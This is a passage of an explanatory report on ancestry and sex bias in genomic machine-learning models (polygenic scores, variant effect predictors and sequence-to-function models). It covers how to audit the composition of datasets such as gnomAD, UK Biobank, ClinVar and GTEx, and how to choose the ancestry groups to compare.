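# Ancestry and Sex Bias in Genomic Machine-Learning Models, and How to Test for It

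## Genomic prediction models and the data they learn from

Genomic prediction models are statistical and machine-learning models that use DNA to predict things such as a person's risk of a disease, the harm a single DNA change is likely to do, or the activity of a gene in a given tissue. They learn from large collections of genomes, medical records and laboratory measurements. Most of the people in those collections have European ancestry. *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics* (Navoly) reports that 86% of published genetic association studies are based on data from such people. Many models also ignore sex or leave out the X chromosome.

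Anyone who tests a genomic prediction model, or judges someone else's test, needs to know whether the model works equally well for people of different ancestry and sex, and what data would show this. Here, a genetic ancestry group is a set of people whom researchers classify together because their DNA resembles the same reference sample. It is not the same as a race or an ethnicity. An underrepresented group has far fewer people in the data than the model's main training group.

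### Variants, their frequencies and the links between them

A variant is a place in the genome where people differ, such as where one person has the DNA letter C and another has a T. Each person has four to five million variants in a genome of about six billion letters, according to *Polygenic risk scores* (2020) from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The versions of a variant are called alleles. Because chromosomes come in pairs, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele. Men usually have only one X chromosome, so they carry at most one copy of an allele on it.

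Allele frequency is the share of chromosomes in a population that carry a given version, or allele, of a variant. The T allele of rs7903146, a variant in the gene *TCF7L2*, raises the risk of type 2 diabetes. *Association of TCF7L2 rs7903146 (C/T) Polymorphism with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* reports that this allele is on about 3.7% of chromosomes in people of East Asian descent, 20.5% in people of African descent and 23.5% in people of European descent. Frequency matters because a variant can account for differences between people only if they carry different versions of it. If an allele has frequency p and each copy shifts a trait by an amount β, the variant contributes roughly 2p(1 − p)β² to the variation in that trait. With the same β everywhere, the *TCF7L2* variant would contribute about five times as much variation among Europeans as among East Asians.

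Linkage disequilibrium (LD) is the tendency of nearby variants to pass from parent to child together, so that one can stand in for another. Geneticists usually measure it with r², the squared correlation between two variants, which runs from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (each variant fully predicts the other). A second variant in *TCF7L2*, rs12255372, lies about 50,000 DNA letters from the first. *Alternative Splicing of TCF7L2 Gene in Omental and Subcutaneous Adipose Tissue* gives an r² of 0.73 between the two in a sample of 159 people of European descent, so either one predicts the other fairly well.

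LD differs between populations because their histories differ. Each time the body makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes swap segments, and over many generations this breaks the links between neighbouring variants. The people who left Africa 50,000 to 100,000 years ago went through a severe fall in numbers. Populations that stayed in Africa did not go through this bottleneck and, as Navoly explains, they have more genetic diversity and shorter stretches of linked variants than the descendants of those who left.

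### From association study to polygenic score

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests variants across the genome, one by one, for association with a trait; a GWAS of type 2 diabetes, for example, compares how often people with and without the disease carry each allele. For each variant the researchers fit a regression of roughly this form:

trait = covariates + β × (number of copies of the allele) + everything else

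The covariates usually include age, sex and measures of ancestry, and the fitted β is the variant's effect size. Uffelmann, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Genome-wide association studies*, explain that the customary significance threshold, a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, is the usual 0.05 divided by the roughly one million independent common variants in the genome. They also explain why the model includes ancestry. A GWAS of chopstick use that ignored ancestry would pick out variants that are more common in East Asia, even though they have nothing to do with dexterity. A GWAS therefore compares people of similar ancestry or adjusts for the differences. The people whose data are used to estimate the effects are called the discovery sample.

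A GWAS detects variants associated with a trait, but these variants do not necessarily cause it. If one variant affects the trait, its neighbours in strong LD will also pass the significance threshold. The result is a block of correlated variants with the causal one among them or nearby, and researchers often cannot tell from the study which variant is causal.

A polygenic score, which many sources call a polygenic risk score, adds these effects up for one person:

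score = Σ (effect size of variant j × number of copies of its allele that the person carries)

If three variants have effect sizes of 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05, someone with two copies of the first allele, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 − 0.05 × 0 = 0.50. Real scores use from a few dozen to more than a million variants. Linkage disequilibrium (LD) complicates the sum, because adding two linked variants would count the same signal twice. *Methodologies underpinning polygenic risk scores estimation* describes the traditional remedy of keeping only variants that are nearly independent of each other. Other methods keep more variants and shrink their weights. These methods need an estimate of LD, usually from a reference panel of sequenced genomes, which has its own ancestry composition.

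A polygenic score takes a person's allele counts as input and outputs a single number. Its training data are the discovery sample and, often, the LD panel. In medicine, its main purpose is to find people at high risk before they fall ill, so that doctors can offer screening or prevention earlier. The score measures risk only relative to other people. In NHGRI's example, a 22-year-old and a 98-year-old have the same high score for coronary heart disease, but their remaining lifetime risks are very different. To turn a score into a probability of disease, a model needs further information, such as age and the rate of the disease in the population.

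Heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that genetic differences account for, limits how much of that variation any polygenic score can explain. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* cites twin-study estimates of about 70–90% for the heritability of height, and estimates that common variants account for 40–50% of the variation. A score made from common variants therefore cannot explain much more than half of the variation in height, however large the discovery sample. Cromer, Cobran and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations*, point out that the heritability of the same trait is lower where diet, income or other non-genetic influences vary more. The limit can therefore differ between two groups regardless of how a score is built.

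### How a marker loses its meaning in another population

Suppose that one variant causes a disease, and that the GWAS did not measure it but did measure a harmless variant nearby, the marker. In both populations below, 30 of every 100 chromosomes carry the causal allele, 30 carry the marker allele, and the causal allele does the same harm. The numbers are invented.

| Chromosomes, per 100 | Population A | Population B |
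|---|---|---|
| Causal allele and marker allele | 30 | 9 |
| Causal allele only | 0 | 21 |
| Marker allele only | 0 | 21 |
| Neither | 70 | 49 |
| r² between the two variants | 1 | 0 |

In population A, every chromosome with the marker allele also carries the causal allele, and no other chromosome does. A GWAS in population A therefore assigns the marker the full effect of the causal allele, and a score with that weight works well there. In population B, the causal allele is on 9 of the 30 chromosomes with the marker allele and 21 of the 70 without it, which is 30% of each group. The marker doesn't help predict risk in population B, but the score still raises the predicted risk of everyone who has it. The biology and both allele frequencies are the same in the two populations, and only the link between the marker and the causal allele differs. A score that used the causal variant would have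 worked in both.

Real cases usually lie between these extremes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, give the example of a marker whose r² with the causal variant is 0.8 in the discovery population and 0.6 in the population where a doctor wants to use the score. The marker explains 25% less of the variation in the second population (1 − 0.6/0.8), even if the causal variant and its effect are the same in both. Geneticists use the term "portability" for a model's ability to stay as accurate in people unlike those it was trained on.

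### Variant effect predictors

A polygenic score sums many small genetic effects in one person, while a variant effect predictor scores how likely a single DNA change is to damage a gene product or cause disease. This change is typically a missense variant, which swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. Genetic tests find far more missense variants than anyone has studied. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* reports that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public archive of reports on variants and disease, are variants of uncertain significance (VUS). A laboratory does not have the evidence to call a VUS harmful or harmless, so doctors cannot base treatment on it. For most variants, a predictor's score is often the only evidence.

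*From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 174 of these tools. The most common input, used by 64% of them, is evolutionary conservation. If a position has stayed the same across many species, changes there have probably done harm and died out. Other tools use the shape of the protein. A quarter use allele frequency in human populations, because a variant that many people carry is unlikely to cause a severe early-onset disease. This input can make predictions depend on ancestry, since a harmless variant that is common only in a poorly sampled group can look rare and therefore possibly harmful.

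The tools also differ in what they train on. Some learn from variants that laboratories have classified as harmful or harmless, with labels usually taken from ClinVar. Protein language models such as ESM-1b use no clinical labels. They learn to predict hidden amino acids in tens of millions of protein sequences, and they score a variant by comparing the probabilities they assign to the new amino acid and the usual one.

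Under standards that the Association for Molecular Pathology shares with the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, laboratories treat a prediction as one line of evidence alongside others, such as the patient's symptoms and whether the variant is inherited along with the disease in the family. Experts have to estimate from data how much weight a score deserves. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* derived one set of recommended thresholds from rare missense variants in ClinVar that had a clear classification, excluding those on which the tools were known to have trained. The makeup of ClinVar can therefore affect a laboratory's conclusion even when the predictor never used ClinVar.

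### Sequence-to-function models

More than 98% of the observed variation between human genomes lies outside the parts that code for proteins. Many of these variants do nothing, but others change how much of a protein a cell makes, or when. Sequence-to-function models address these variants by predicting gene activity from DNA sequence. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind introduced one such model, AlphaGenome, in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. It takes one million DNA letters and predicts 5,930 human measurements along them, including gene expression, the accessibility of the DNA and the places where cells cut and join RNA. Borzoi, an earlier model, takes about 524,000 letters.

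To score a variant, a user runs the model twice, once on the reference sequence and once on the same sequence with the variant in it, and compares the outputs. For gene expression, *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* uses this formula for both models:

S = log(mean predicted expression with the variant + 0.001) − log(mean predicted expression without it + 0.001)

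The mean is taken over the gene's exons, which are its coding and other retained segments. The small constant keeps the logarithm defined when a prediction is zero. A positive S means the model predicts more expression with the variant.

The training data pair stretches of human and mouse genome with laboratory measurements from cell lines and tissues. The examples come mainly from different positions on the genome, with very little variation in whose genome they come from, so their ancestry balance can't be described by counting patients as in a GWAS. In medicine, these models help researchers interpret non-coding variants that protein-based tools cannot score. For example, *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* applied AlphaGenome to the gene that determines the RhD blood group, which matters for transfusion.

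### Unbalanced data and unequal performance

People often call a genomic model "biased" without saying whether they mean that some groups contribute far fewer people to its data than others, or that it makes more or worse errors in some groups. Counting the people from each group in the data can establish the first claim, but establishing unequal performance requires testing the model on enough people from each group and reporting each group's results separately.

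Blaga, Mihuț and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Genomic Data Analysis*, write that uneven population representation limits how well models generalize. This is a reasonable general expectation, and the marker example gives a mechanism for it, but it is still a hypothesis for any particular model. If the score contains the causal variant, or a marker whose link to the cause is equally strong in every population, an all-European discovery sample need not reduce accuracy through LD. The effect also depends on how the model is trained. ClinVar overrepresents people of European ancestry, but Bulloni and colleagues note that this does not directly affect predictors that never train on its labels.

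A polygenic score can also predict less accurately for a group that is well represented in the discovery sample. Cromer and colleagues describe two ways a score can lose accuracy in a population. The discovery sample may lack people from that population, or social conditions that change the effect of genetic risk may differ between that population and the one sampled. In the second case, adding genomes from the missing group may not restore accuracy. Similarly, if half the discovery sample are women, a score that uses one weight per variant for everyone can still predict better in one sex. The same allele may have a larger effect in men than in women, or other causes of the disease may vary more in one sex.

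Unbalanced data also make testing less reliable. A group that is small in the training data is often small in the test data too, so unequal performance can go unnoticed, or an apparent gap can be due to chance.

A sound test begins by counting who is in the training and reference data. The tester then chooses which groups to compare, and the measures and sample sizes that could reveal a difference between them. After that, the tester can interpret the evidence on polygenic scores across ancestries, on differences between the sexes, and on variant effect predictors and sequence-to-function models. If there is a gap, developers can try to change the model, or someone can collect the missing data. The last step is deciding whether to use the model for a particular group, which depends on how much of the evidence is firm.

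## Counting who is in the training and reference data

An audit of a genomic model's data lists every dataset that went into the model and counts the people in each by ancestry and sex. The list should include LD panels, allele frequency databases and any sample the developers used to tune the model. For each dataset, the auditor should note whether the numbers refer to people, samples, chromosomes or variants, how many entries have no ancestry or sex label, and whether the same person can appear more than once. Published figures on diversity in genomics often disagree because they differ on these points.

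### Association studies and UK Biobank

The GWAS Catalog is a public list of published association studies. *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* (Corpas, Pius and colleagues, 2024) reports that people of European descent made up 86.5% of the Catalog's participants in 2023. The GWAS Diversity Monitor, a dashboard that draws on the Catalog, has shown higher figures. Its host, the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at Oxford, puts the European share at 89.31% when the dashboard opened in March 2020, and at 95.67% on a later, undated page. Corpas and colleagues read 94.48% from the dashboard in September 2024. The most recent published figure, 90.53% for mid-2025, appears in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) and apparently came from the Monitor.

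The Monitor counts a person again in every study that uses their data. For 2021 it showed 3,675.9 million participants in the United Kingdom, or about 55 for each of the country's 67 million inhabitants. Much of this repetition comes from UK Biobank, a research collection that links DNA to health records, and most of its participants are White British.

Counting the same people again in each study that uses their data can change the European share. Suppose one biobank holds 425,000 Europeans and another holds 75,000 East Asians, so that 85% of the people are European. If researchers publish 20 studies on the first biobank and four on the second, Europeans account for 8.5 million of 8.8 million participations, or 97%, although the people in the biobanks are the same. Corpas and colleagues warn that such double counting may make diversity look worse than it is, since the absolute number of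 non-European genomes is growing.

Double counting explains only part of the gap between 86.5% and 95.67%, because the Catalog also lists participants study by study. Corpas and colleagues attribute a fall in the Catalog's non-European share, from 19% in 2016 to 14% in 2021, to reuse of the same European datasets. The rest of the gap probably comes from different dates and different ways of handling replication samples and people with missing or mixed labels. None of these percentages is a share of distinct people, and Navoly's figure of 86% is a share of studies.

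The composition of a polygenic score's discovery sample matters more for testing that score than the average for the field. UK Biobank has about 425,000 participants in its White British subsample and about 35,000 "non-Europeans", whom researchers regularly leave out of their analyses. A score trained on the White British subsample has an entirely European discovery sample, even though the biobank also includes non-Europeans. Slightly more than half of UK Biobank's participants are women, but an auditor should count the women actually included in the analysis, since exclusions and missing diagnoses can change the balance.

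### gnomAD and variants that nobody has seen

The Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD) is the usual place to look up how common a variant is. Its fourth version covers 807,162 people, 730,947 with exomes (mainly the protein-coding parts of the genome) and 76,215 with whole genomes. According to the release notes from gnomAD (2023), 416,555 of the exomes come from UK Biobank, which is more than half of everyone in the database. The new version has more non-European people than earlier ones, but the UK Biobank exomes raise its European share. A polygenic score trained on UK Biobank and a predictor that uses gnomAD frequencies also depend largely on the same people.

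Dai, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the genetic susceptibility prevalence of primary ciliary dyskinesia*, list the number of people in each group in gnomAD version 4.1. Their rows add up to 807,618, which is 456 too many. They count 31,712 people without an assigned group, while gnomAD's own account of its ancestry groups (2023) gives 31,256. The difference is also 456, which is the number of Amish people, so the larger figure evidently counts the Amish a second time. A forum user, gm-bee, had noticed in *What is the total size of each ancestry group in v4?* that a chart on gnomAD's statistics page combined the Amish with the people without an assigned group. The rows below use gnomAD's figure and add up exactly.

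| Genetic ancestry group | People | Share of total | Upper bound on the frequency of an unseen variant, per million chromosomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European (non-Finnish) | 590,031 | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| South Asian | 45,546 | 5.6% | 33 |
| African/African American | 37,545 | 4.7% | 40 |
| European (Finnish) | 32,026 | 4.0% | 47 |
| Admixed American | 30,019 | 3.7% | 50 |
| East Asian | 22,448 | 2.8% | 67 |
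| Ashkenazi Jewish | 14,804 | 1.8% | 101 |
| Middle Eastern | 3,031 | 0.4% | 495 |
| Amish | 456 | 0.1% | 3,289 |
| Remaining individuals | 31,256 | 3.9% | not one group |

The last column shows how much an absence from the database reveals. If an allele has frequency p, the probability that n independently sampled chromosomes all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

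(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With two copies per person, the non-Finnish Europeans contribute 1,180,062 chromosomes and the Middle Eastern group 6,062. A variant that none of the non-Finnish Europeans carry has a frequency of at most about 0.0000025 in that group. For the Middle Eastern group, the limit is about 0.0005, almost 200 times higher.

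Suppose a dominant disease affects one person in 100,000 and everyone with a causal variant falls ill. No causal variant can then have an allele frequency above 5 per million, because its carriers would outnumber the patients. A variant's absence among the non-Finnish Europeans shows that it is rare enough in that group to be a cause, but its absence in the Middle Eastern group shows very little. A harmless variant with a frequency of 100 per million there is 20 times too common to cause the disease, yet there is a 55% chance that none of the 3,031 people carries it. A predictor that takes allele frequency as an input would receive a zero in both cases.

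The formula assumes that the people are unrelated, that they represent the population, and that sequencing worked at that position in all of them. The correct n is the number of chromosomes with a usable reading there. For a variant far from any coding sequence, usually only the whole genomes count. In *gnomAD v4 genome and exome sample counts per genetic ancestry groups*, gnomAD staff told Eveliina that 5,316 of the Finns had whole genomes. The Finnish bound for such a variant is therefore about 280 per million, not 47. On most of the X chromosome, men contribute only one copy each, which raises the bound further.

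Estimates from small groups are also unstable when variants do turn up. Dai and colleagues used gnomAD frequencies to estimate how many people have the genotypes for primary ciliary dyskinesia, an inherited disease of the airways. Their highest estimate was 1 in 4,744, for the Middle Eastern group, compared with 1 in 19,315 for non-Finnish Europeans. But the 95% interval for the Middle Eastern group, about 1 in 430 to 1 in 53,000, contains the whole European interval. These data are not enough to conclude that the disease is more common in the Middle Eastern group, although other evidence may be.

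gnomAD v4 is roughly balanced by sex overall, with 406,265 XX and 400,897 XY people when the exome and genome figures in *XX and XY sample numbers for v4 exomes and genomes* are added together. This balance does not hold within ancestry groups. In reply to Spitzer, in *Sex-stratified sample sizes for gnomAD v3 nfe population*, gnomAD staff reported 19,686 XX and 14,343 XY genomes for non-Finnish Europeans, or 58% XX. Subtracting these from the v3 totals leaves the other groups combined at 46% XX. An auditor should therefore ask for a table of ancestry by sex, because separate totals for ancestry and sex don't show how many women of African ancestry, for example, are in the data.

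All of these counts depend on how gnomAD assigns people to groups. Its analysts used principal component analysis to reduce the DNA data to a few axes of genetic similarity. They then trained a classifier on people whose ancestry labels came from the contributing studies. Anyone the classifier could not place with enough confidence went into "Remaining individuals". gnomAD notes that a poorly sampled group may not form its own cluster, so this category may include some of the people an auditor most wants to count.

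Quality control can also change a dataset's composition. The team found that a filter in version 3.1.2 had mistakenly removed highly diverse samples because it treated their unusual statistics as signs of bad data. For version 4, they rewrote the filter to also compare each sample with its 50 nearest genetic neighbours. Anyone building a dataset can check for this by counting the samples in each group before and after filtering.

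### Databases of variant labels

ClinVar can't be audited by counting people, because its entries are variants. *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans* (Gudmundsson, Singer-Berk and colleagues, 2025) reports that ClinVar holds more than 3.6 million records on over 2.4 million unique variants, mostly from diagnostic laboratories. A record gives the laboratory's classification and, if the laboratory chooses, the disease and the evidence. Most variants (77.3%) have a classification from only one laboratory. The ancestry of the patients behind a record is usually unavailable, and one record may rest on a single patient or on dozens.

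An auditor can instead look up the ClinVar variants in gnomAD and see which groups carry them. Gudmundsson and colleagues found 83.6% of the benign or likely benign variants in at least one person in gnomAD, but only 30.0% of the pathogenic or likely pathogenic ones. Much of the difference arises because harmful variants are rarer. The ClinVar labels also depend partly on gnomAD frequencies, since laboratories treat a variant as benign if it is too common in any ancestry group to cause the disease. A harmless variant found mainly in a group with few people in gnomAD is less likely to be labeled benign on this evidence. A predictor trained on ClinVar may therefore reflect gnomAD's imbalance even if it doesn't use gnomAD directly.

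Leaving a group out of a reference database can hide evidence about a variant's effects. The p.Gly45Glu variant in the hearing gene *GJB2* causes a severe and sometimes fatal skin disease, but Gudmundsson and colleagues found it in 35 people in gnomAD. All 35 also carried a second variant that cuts the same protein short. In the one person whose raw data they could examine, both variants were on the same copy of the gene, so the harmful protein was probably never completed. Of the 35 people, 34 were in the East Asian group, so a database without East Asian genomes would almost certainly have missed this exception. The researchers looked for similar cases elsewhere and found no evidence that they are common.

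PharmGKB is a database of how genetic variants affect responses to drugs. Corpas and colleagues report that people of European descent make up more than 63% of its study participants with a population label, which is 46.5 percentage points above their share of the world's population. Central and South Asians are the most underrepresented, at 25.1 points below their share, followed by sub-Saharan Africans at 14.6 points below.

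The gene *CYP2D6* helps the body process up to a quarter of commonly used drugs. Some people have extra working copies and process these drugs unusually fast. Because the body converts codeine into morphine, an ordinary codeine tablet can give them a toxic dose. Corpas and colleagues used PharmGKB's annotations of known alleles to estimate how common each type of metabolism is in different populations. They classified 18% of Oceanians as ultrarapid metabolizers, compared with 4% of people globally. The result was "indeterminate" for 35% of sub-Saharan Africans, but for no more than 9% of any other group. The researchers think this is mostly because African populations carry alleles whose effects are not yet established. A model that relies on these annotations would lack a known metabolism type for about a third of this group, and an accuracy figure calculated only from people with a determinate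 result would leave them out.

Corpas, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) report in *Addressing Ancestry and Sex Bias in Pharmacogenomics* that pharmacogenomic research has also historically included too few women, and that women have significantly more adverse drug reactions than men. They attribute this difference to women's underrepresentation in clinical trials. This is plausible, since a dose chosen mainly from men's results may be too high for many women. However, differences in body size, the number of medicines people take and how often they report side effects could also contribute, and a count of participants cannot separate these causes.

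### The reference genome and GTEx

Much of the input DNA sequence for AlphaGenome and Borzoi comes from the human reference genome. About 70% of GRCh38, the version that gnomAD and many models use, comes from one man, who probably had both African and European ancestors. At each position, the reference mostly has one version of the sequence, whoever supplied it, so his ancestry is a poor guide to how well it represents other people. An auditor should look for sequences that are missing from the reference, some of which researchers in the Human Pangenome Project have recovered by assembling genomes from many people.

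One large source of the laboratory measurements in the training data is the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx), which measured gene activity in tissues from people who had died. Roughly 85% of its donors are White and two thirds are men. Researchers also use GTEx to estimate how much a variant changes a gene's activity, and these estimates come mainly from White donors even when the variant is more common in other populations. For example, Pomales-Matos and colleagues selected variants linked to heart disease separately for each ancestry, then looked up their effects on gene activity in heart tissue in GTEx. This method can show that the relevant variants differ between populations, but it cannot show that a variant has a different effect in people of African ancestry.

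### Single-cell atlases

Single-cell atlases record which genes are active in individual cells, and developers use them to train general-purpose models of cell biology such as scGPT and Geneformer. In *Are different populations fairly represented in single-cell omic atlases?*, Yang, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) audited three of these atlases. The Human Cell Atlas covers many tissues, the Human Tumor Atlas Network (HTAN) covers cancers, and PsychAD covers brain disorders. They collected ancestry and sex labels from the atlases and, for the Human Cell Atlas, from the linked publications too.

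| | Human Cell Atlas | HTAN | PsychAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 10,125 | 1,959 | 1,494 |
| No ancestry label | 69.9% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| European, share of all samples | 17.0% | 69% | 65.9% |
| European, share of labelled samples | 56.5% | 78.3% | 66.3% |
| Asian, share of labelled samples | 21.1% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| African, share of labelled samples | 10.4% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Latino, share of labelled samples | 6.2% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
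| Female / male / not reported | 34.0 / 36.6 / 29.4% | 74.3 / 21.1 / 4.6% | 51.6 / 48.4 / 0% |

In the Human Cell Atlas, Europeans account for 17.0% of all samples, or 56.5% of labelled samples. Unless the labels are missing at random, neither figure estimates the true share. Yang and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest possible share, 17.0%, by assuming that none of the 7,082 unlabelled samples came from Europeans. If all of them did, the share would be 86.9%. Even the minimum is above the 9.4% that Yang and colleagues use as Europe's share of the world population, so by this standard the atlas overrepresents Europeans, whatever the reason for the missing labels.

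The same calculation is less conclusive for other groups. The Asian share could be anywhere from about 6% to 76%, a range that includes Asia's 59.4% share of the world population. Asians are probably underrepresented in the Human Cell Atlas, but the labels do not prove it. In HTAN, where few labels are missing, the shortage of Asian samples is much clearer.

Whether a group is overrepresented also depends on the comparison population. Yang and colleagues compared PsychAD's Alzheimer's cases with US patients who have Alzheimer's or related dementias. People of African ancestry are overrepresented, at 17.2% of cases and 12.2% of patients, while Asians are underrepresented, at 1.4% of cases and 6.6% of patients. HTAN's large female majority is mostly due to breast cancer, which accounts for half of its samples. But women also provided 68.4% of its liver tumour samples with a recorded sex, a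 higher share than among US liver cancer patients.

Ancestry also varies by tissue in the Human Cell Atlas. Among labelled samples, 82.9% of those from skin are European, while 41.7% of the immune samples are Asian. Comparing a model's errors on all European and all Asian samples would therefore partly compare skin samples with immune samples, so the audit should count people by ancestry within each tissue. Yang and colleagues note that a controlled comparison of single-cell models by donor ancestry still needs to be done, so the effect of the atlases' well-documented imbalance on the models is not yet well documented.

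### Missing labels

Labels are often missing outside the Human Cell Atlas too. In *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI*, Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2026) used a program to search 4,514 abstracts of "omics" papers from 2015 to 2024 for phrases that describe the study population. Omics is the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins or other molecules. The program found ancestry or ethnicity in 2.7% of the abstracts and sex or gender in 3.1%. Ancestry appeared in 6.0% of genomics abstracts but only 0.6% of those on transcriptomics, the study of gene activity.

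These percentages are too low because the program missed most descriptions of participants. The researchers compared it with human readers on 40 abstracts and five characteristics, including age and geographic origin. It detected only 12.5% of the instances the readers found. The published error rates imply that the readers found about 16 instances in 200 checks, while the program flagged six, four of which were false alarms. The true rate may therefore be two or three times the program's, though 40 abstracts are too few for a reliable correction. Some papers also describe their participants only in the full text. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, most abstracts do not describe the ancestry or sex of the people studied.

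Corpas and colleagues see the growing number of GWAS with missing ancestry information as a sign of precision, because researchers have become less willing to treat race or ethnicity as a substitute for genetic ancestry. But testers still can't calculate a model's accuracy in women of African ancestry without knowing which samples came from them.

Sometimes a tester can recover missing sex and ancestry labels from the DNA. The gnomAD team inferred sex by comparing the amount of sequence from the X and Y chromosomes with the amount from chromosome 20, and they inferred ancestry groups from genetic similarity. Both methods need data on individuals, which privacy rules often keep out of public releases. A tester who has only an unlabeled table of gene activity may still be able to infer sex from genes on the Y chromosome, but ancestry is much harder to recover. In that case the tester has to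 ask the original researchers for the labels or find another test set.

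## Choosing the groups to compare

Once the labels are available, a tester has to divide people into strata, the subgroups for which the test gives separate results, such as women of African ancestry. This division determines which failures the test can detect. If a model works poorly for East Africans, a test with a single stratum for all of Africa may miss that failure.

### Race, ethnicity, geography and ancestry

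Health records and research databases often treat several kinds of population label as interchangeable. *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), a US National Academies report, defines each kind and recommends when to use it. It defines genetic ancestry as the set of paths through a family tree by which a person inherited DNA from particular ancestors. Researchers can't observe these paths directly, so they infer them from genetic similarity, a measurable resemblance between genomes.

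| Label | What it describes | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A social category based on beliefs about shared descent and biology | Does the model fail more often for people who face racism? |
| Ethnicity | A claim of shared heritage, based mostly on culture, language or religion | Does it fail more often in a community with its own diet or customs? |
| Country of birth or residence | Where a person was born or lives | Does it fail more often where healthcare or living conditions differ? |
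| Genetic similarity | How closely a person's DNA resembles a reference sample | Does it fail more often where allele frequencies or LD differ from the training data? |

The committee advises researchers not to use race as a substitute for genetic variation, and to use it in analysis only for some studies of health disparities. For polygenic prediction, it considers genetic similarity sufficient. If researchers suspect that air pollution or income causes a gap, they should measure that factor directly, because all these labels are poor substitutes for a person's environment.

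The National Academies also recommend applying the same kind of label to everyone in a study. Genetic datasets often break this rule. In gnomAD, for example, the group name "African/African American" combines a continent with an ethnicity, while "East Asian" refers to a region and "Finnish" to a nationality. Researchers can use two kinds of label together if everyone gets both. Labeling people by geography and ethnicity, for instance, distinguishes Kurds in Iraq from Kurds in Turkey.

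### How researchers assign ancestry groups

Most researchers assign people to groups much as gnomAD does, using principal component axes and a cut-off for how closely a person must resemble a group. The axes and groups usually come from a reference panel, a set of genomes from people whose origins are recorded.

Karczewski, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Pan-UK Biobank GWAS improves discovery, analysis of genetic architecture, and resolution*, sorted UK Biobank participants into six ancestry groups. They assigned a person to a group only if their classifier gave that group a probability above 0.5, then removed people who lay far from their group's centre. This left 42,535 people unclassified, about twice as many as the 20,800 in the five non-European groups combined. Most of the unclassified people had initially been assigned to the European group.

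A Broad Institute protocol for the same biobank used a smaller reference panel and required a probability above 0.9. Its admixed American group was smaller, at 687 people instead of 980, but its African group was larger, at 7,507 instead of 6,636, even though the protocol used a stricter cut-off and removed relatives. Differences in the reference panels and the rules for removing outliers probably explain this. Two teams can therefore report results for "the African group in UK Biobank" and mean different sets of people.

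No calculation can find the correct cut-off. In a forum reply, gnomAD staff describe it as a balance between assigning too many people and too few to "artificially created groups". They choose the number of axes by looking at plots until they no longer see distinct clusters. The axes also depend on who is in the sample. *Genetic ancestry*, documentation from the British research programme Our Future Health, explains that analysts randomly removed people from overrepresented regions before building the reference panel, because uneven sampling can distort the axes.

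Tallman, in *Inclusive ancestry group assignment in genetics research*, shows that the choice of reference panel affects how many people can be assigned to an ancestry group. He compared 78,195 participants in the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing study, with the five continental groups of the 1000 Genomes Project. He assigned people to a group if their F<sub>ST</sub>, a measure of how far allele frequencies differ between populations, was below 0.002. This left 4,498 people (6%) without a group. Using the same cut-off with a panel of 21 populations from UK Biobank, he could assign 1,773 of them. Of these, 72% went into the East African, North African or Middle Eastern groups, which have no close match in the 1000 Genomes panel.

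Tallman also used the new groups to compare how many variants the project's software had reported to doctors as the best candidates for causing a patient's rare disease. East African patients had on average 2.9 times as many as European patients and 1.8 times as many as patients in the other African group. He attributes this to the frequency databases, whose African samples come almost entirely from West Africans and African Americans. Variants common only in East Africa therefore look rare, and the software keeps them as candidates. The older panel would have hidden this difference, because it would have left East African patients unassigned or included them in a general African average.

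There is other evidence against using a single African stratum. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* found that polygenic score accuracy differs as much between African ancestries from different regions as between continental ancestries outside Africa. Genomics England, which runs the 100,000 Genomes Project, advises its researchers not to use a single "African" group when assigning ancestry.

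### People of mixed ancestry

Someone with a European mother and an East Asian father lies between two reference groups and will often remain unassigned. Other people with mixed ancestry pass the cut-off and join a group whose members differ widely in ancestry. In gnomAD's African/African American group, only 32% of people have more than 95% African ancestry, and most of the others have both African and European ancestry (gnomAD, 2024).

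Group averages can be misleading for such people. Suppose a variant is on 10% of the chromosome segments that resemble an African reference panel and on none of those that resemble a European one. If a fifth of the group's segments are European-like, the variant's frequency in the group is 8%. That is too low for members with only African-like segments (expected frequency 10%) and too high for members with half of each (5%). Local ancestry inference avoids this problem by comparing each segment of a person's genome with the reference panels separately. Researchers can then estimate the variant's frequency for each kind of segment, although the estimates still depend on the panels.

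Geneticists usually call people with recent ancestors from distant regions "admixed". The National Academies point out that everyone is admixed over a long enough period, and that the term can wrongly suggest that the source populations were once uniform. They recommend naming the comparison instead. A researcher might write that 73% of a person's genome most resembles a British panel and 27% a Yoruba panel from Ibadan in Nigeria. *The racist origins, racialist connotations, and purity assumptions* proposes dropping the word "admixture" from human population genetics altogether. Naming the panels also tells readers which ones to use if they want to repeat the test.

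### Genetic distance instead of groups

A tester can also avoid boundaries by measuring each person's genetic distance, which is how far their genome lies from the centre of the discovery sample. The simplest version is ordinary straight-line distance on the principal component axes:

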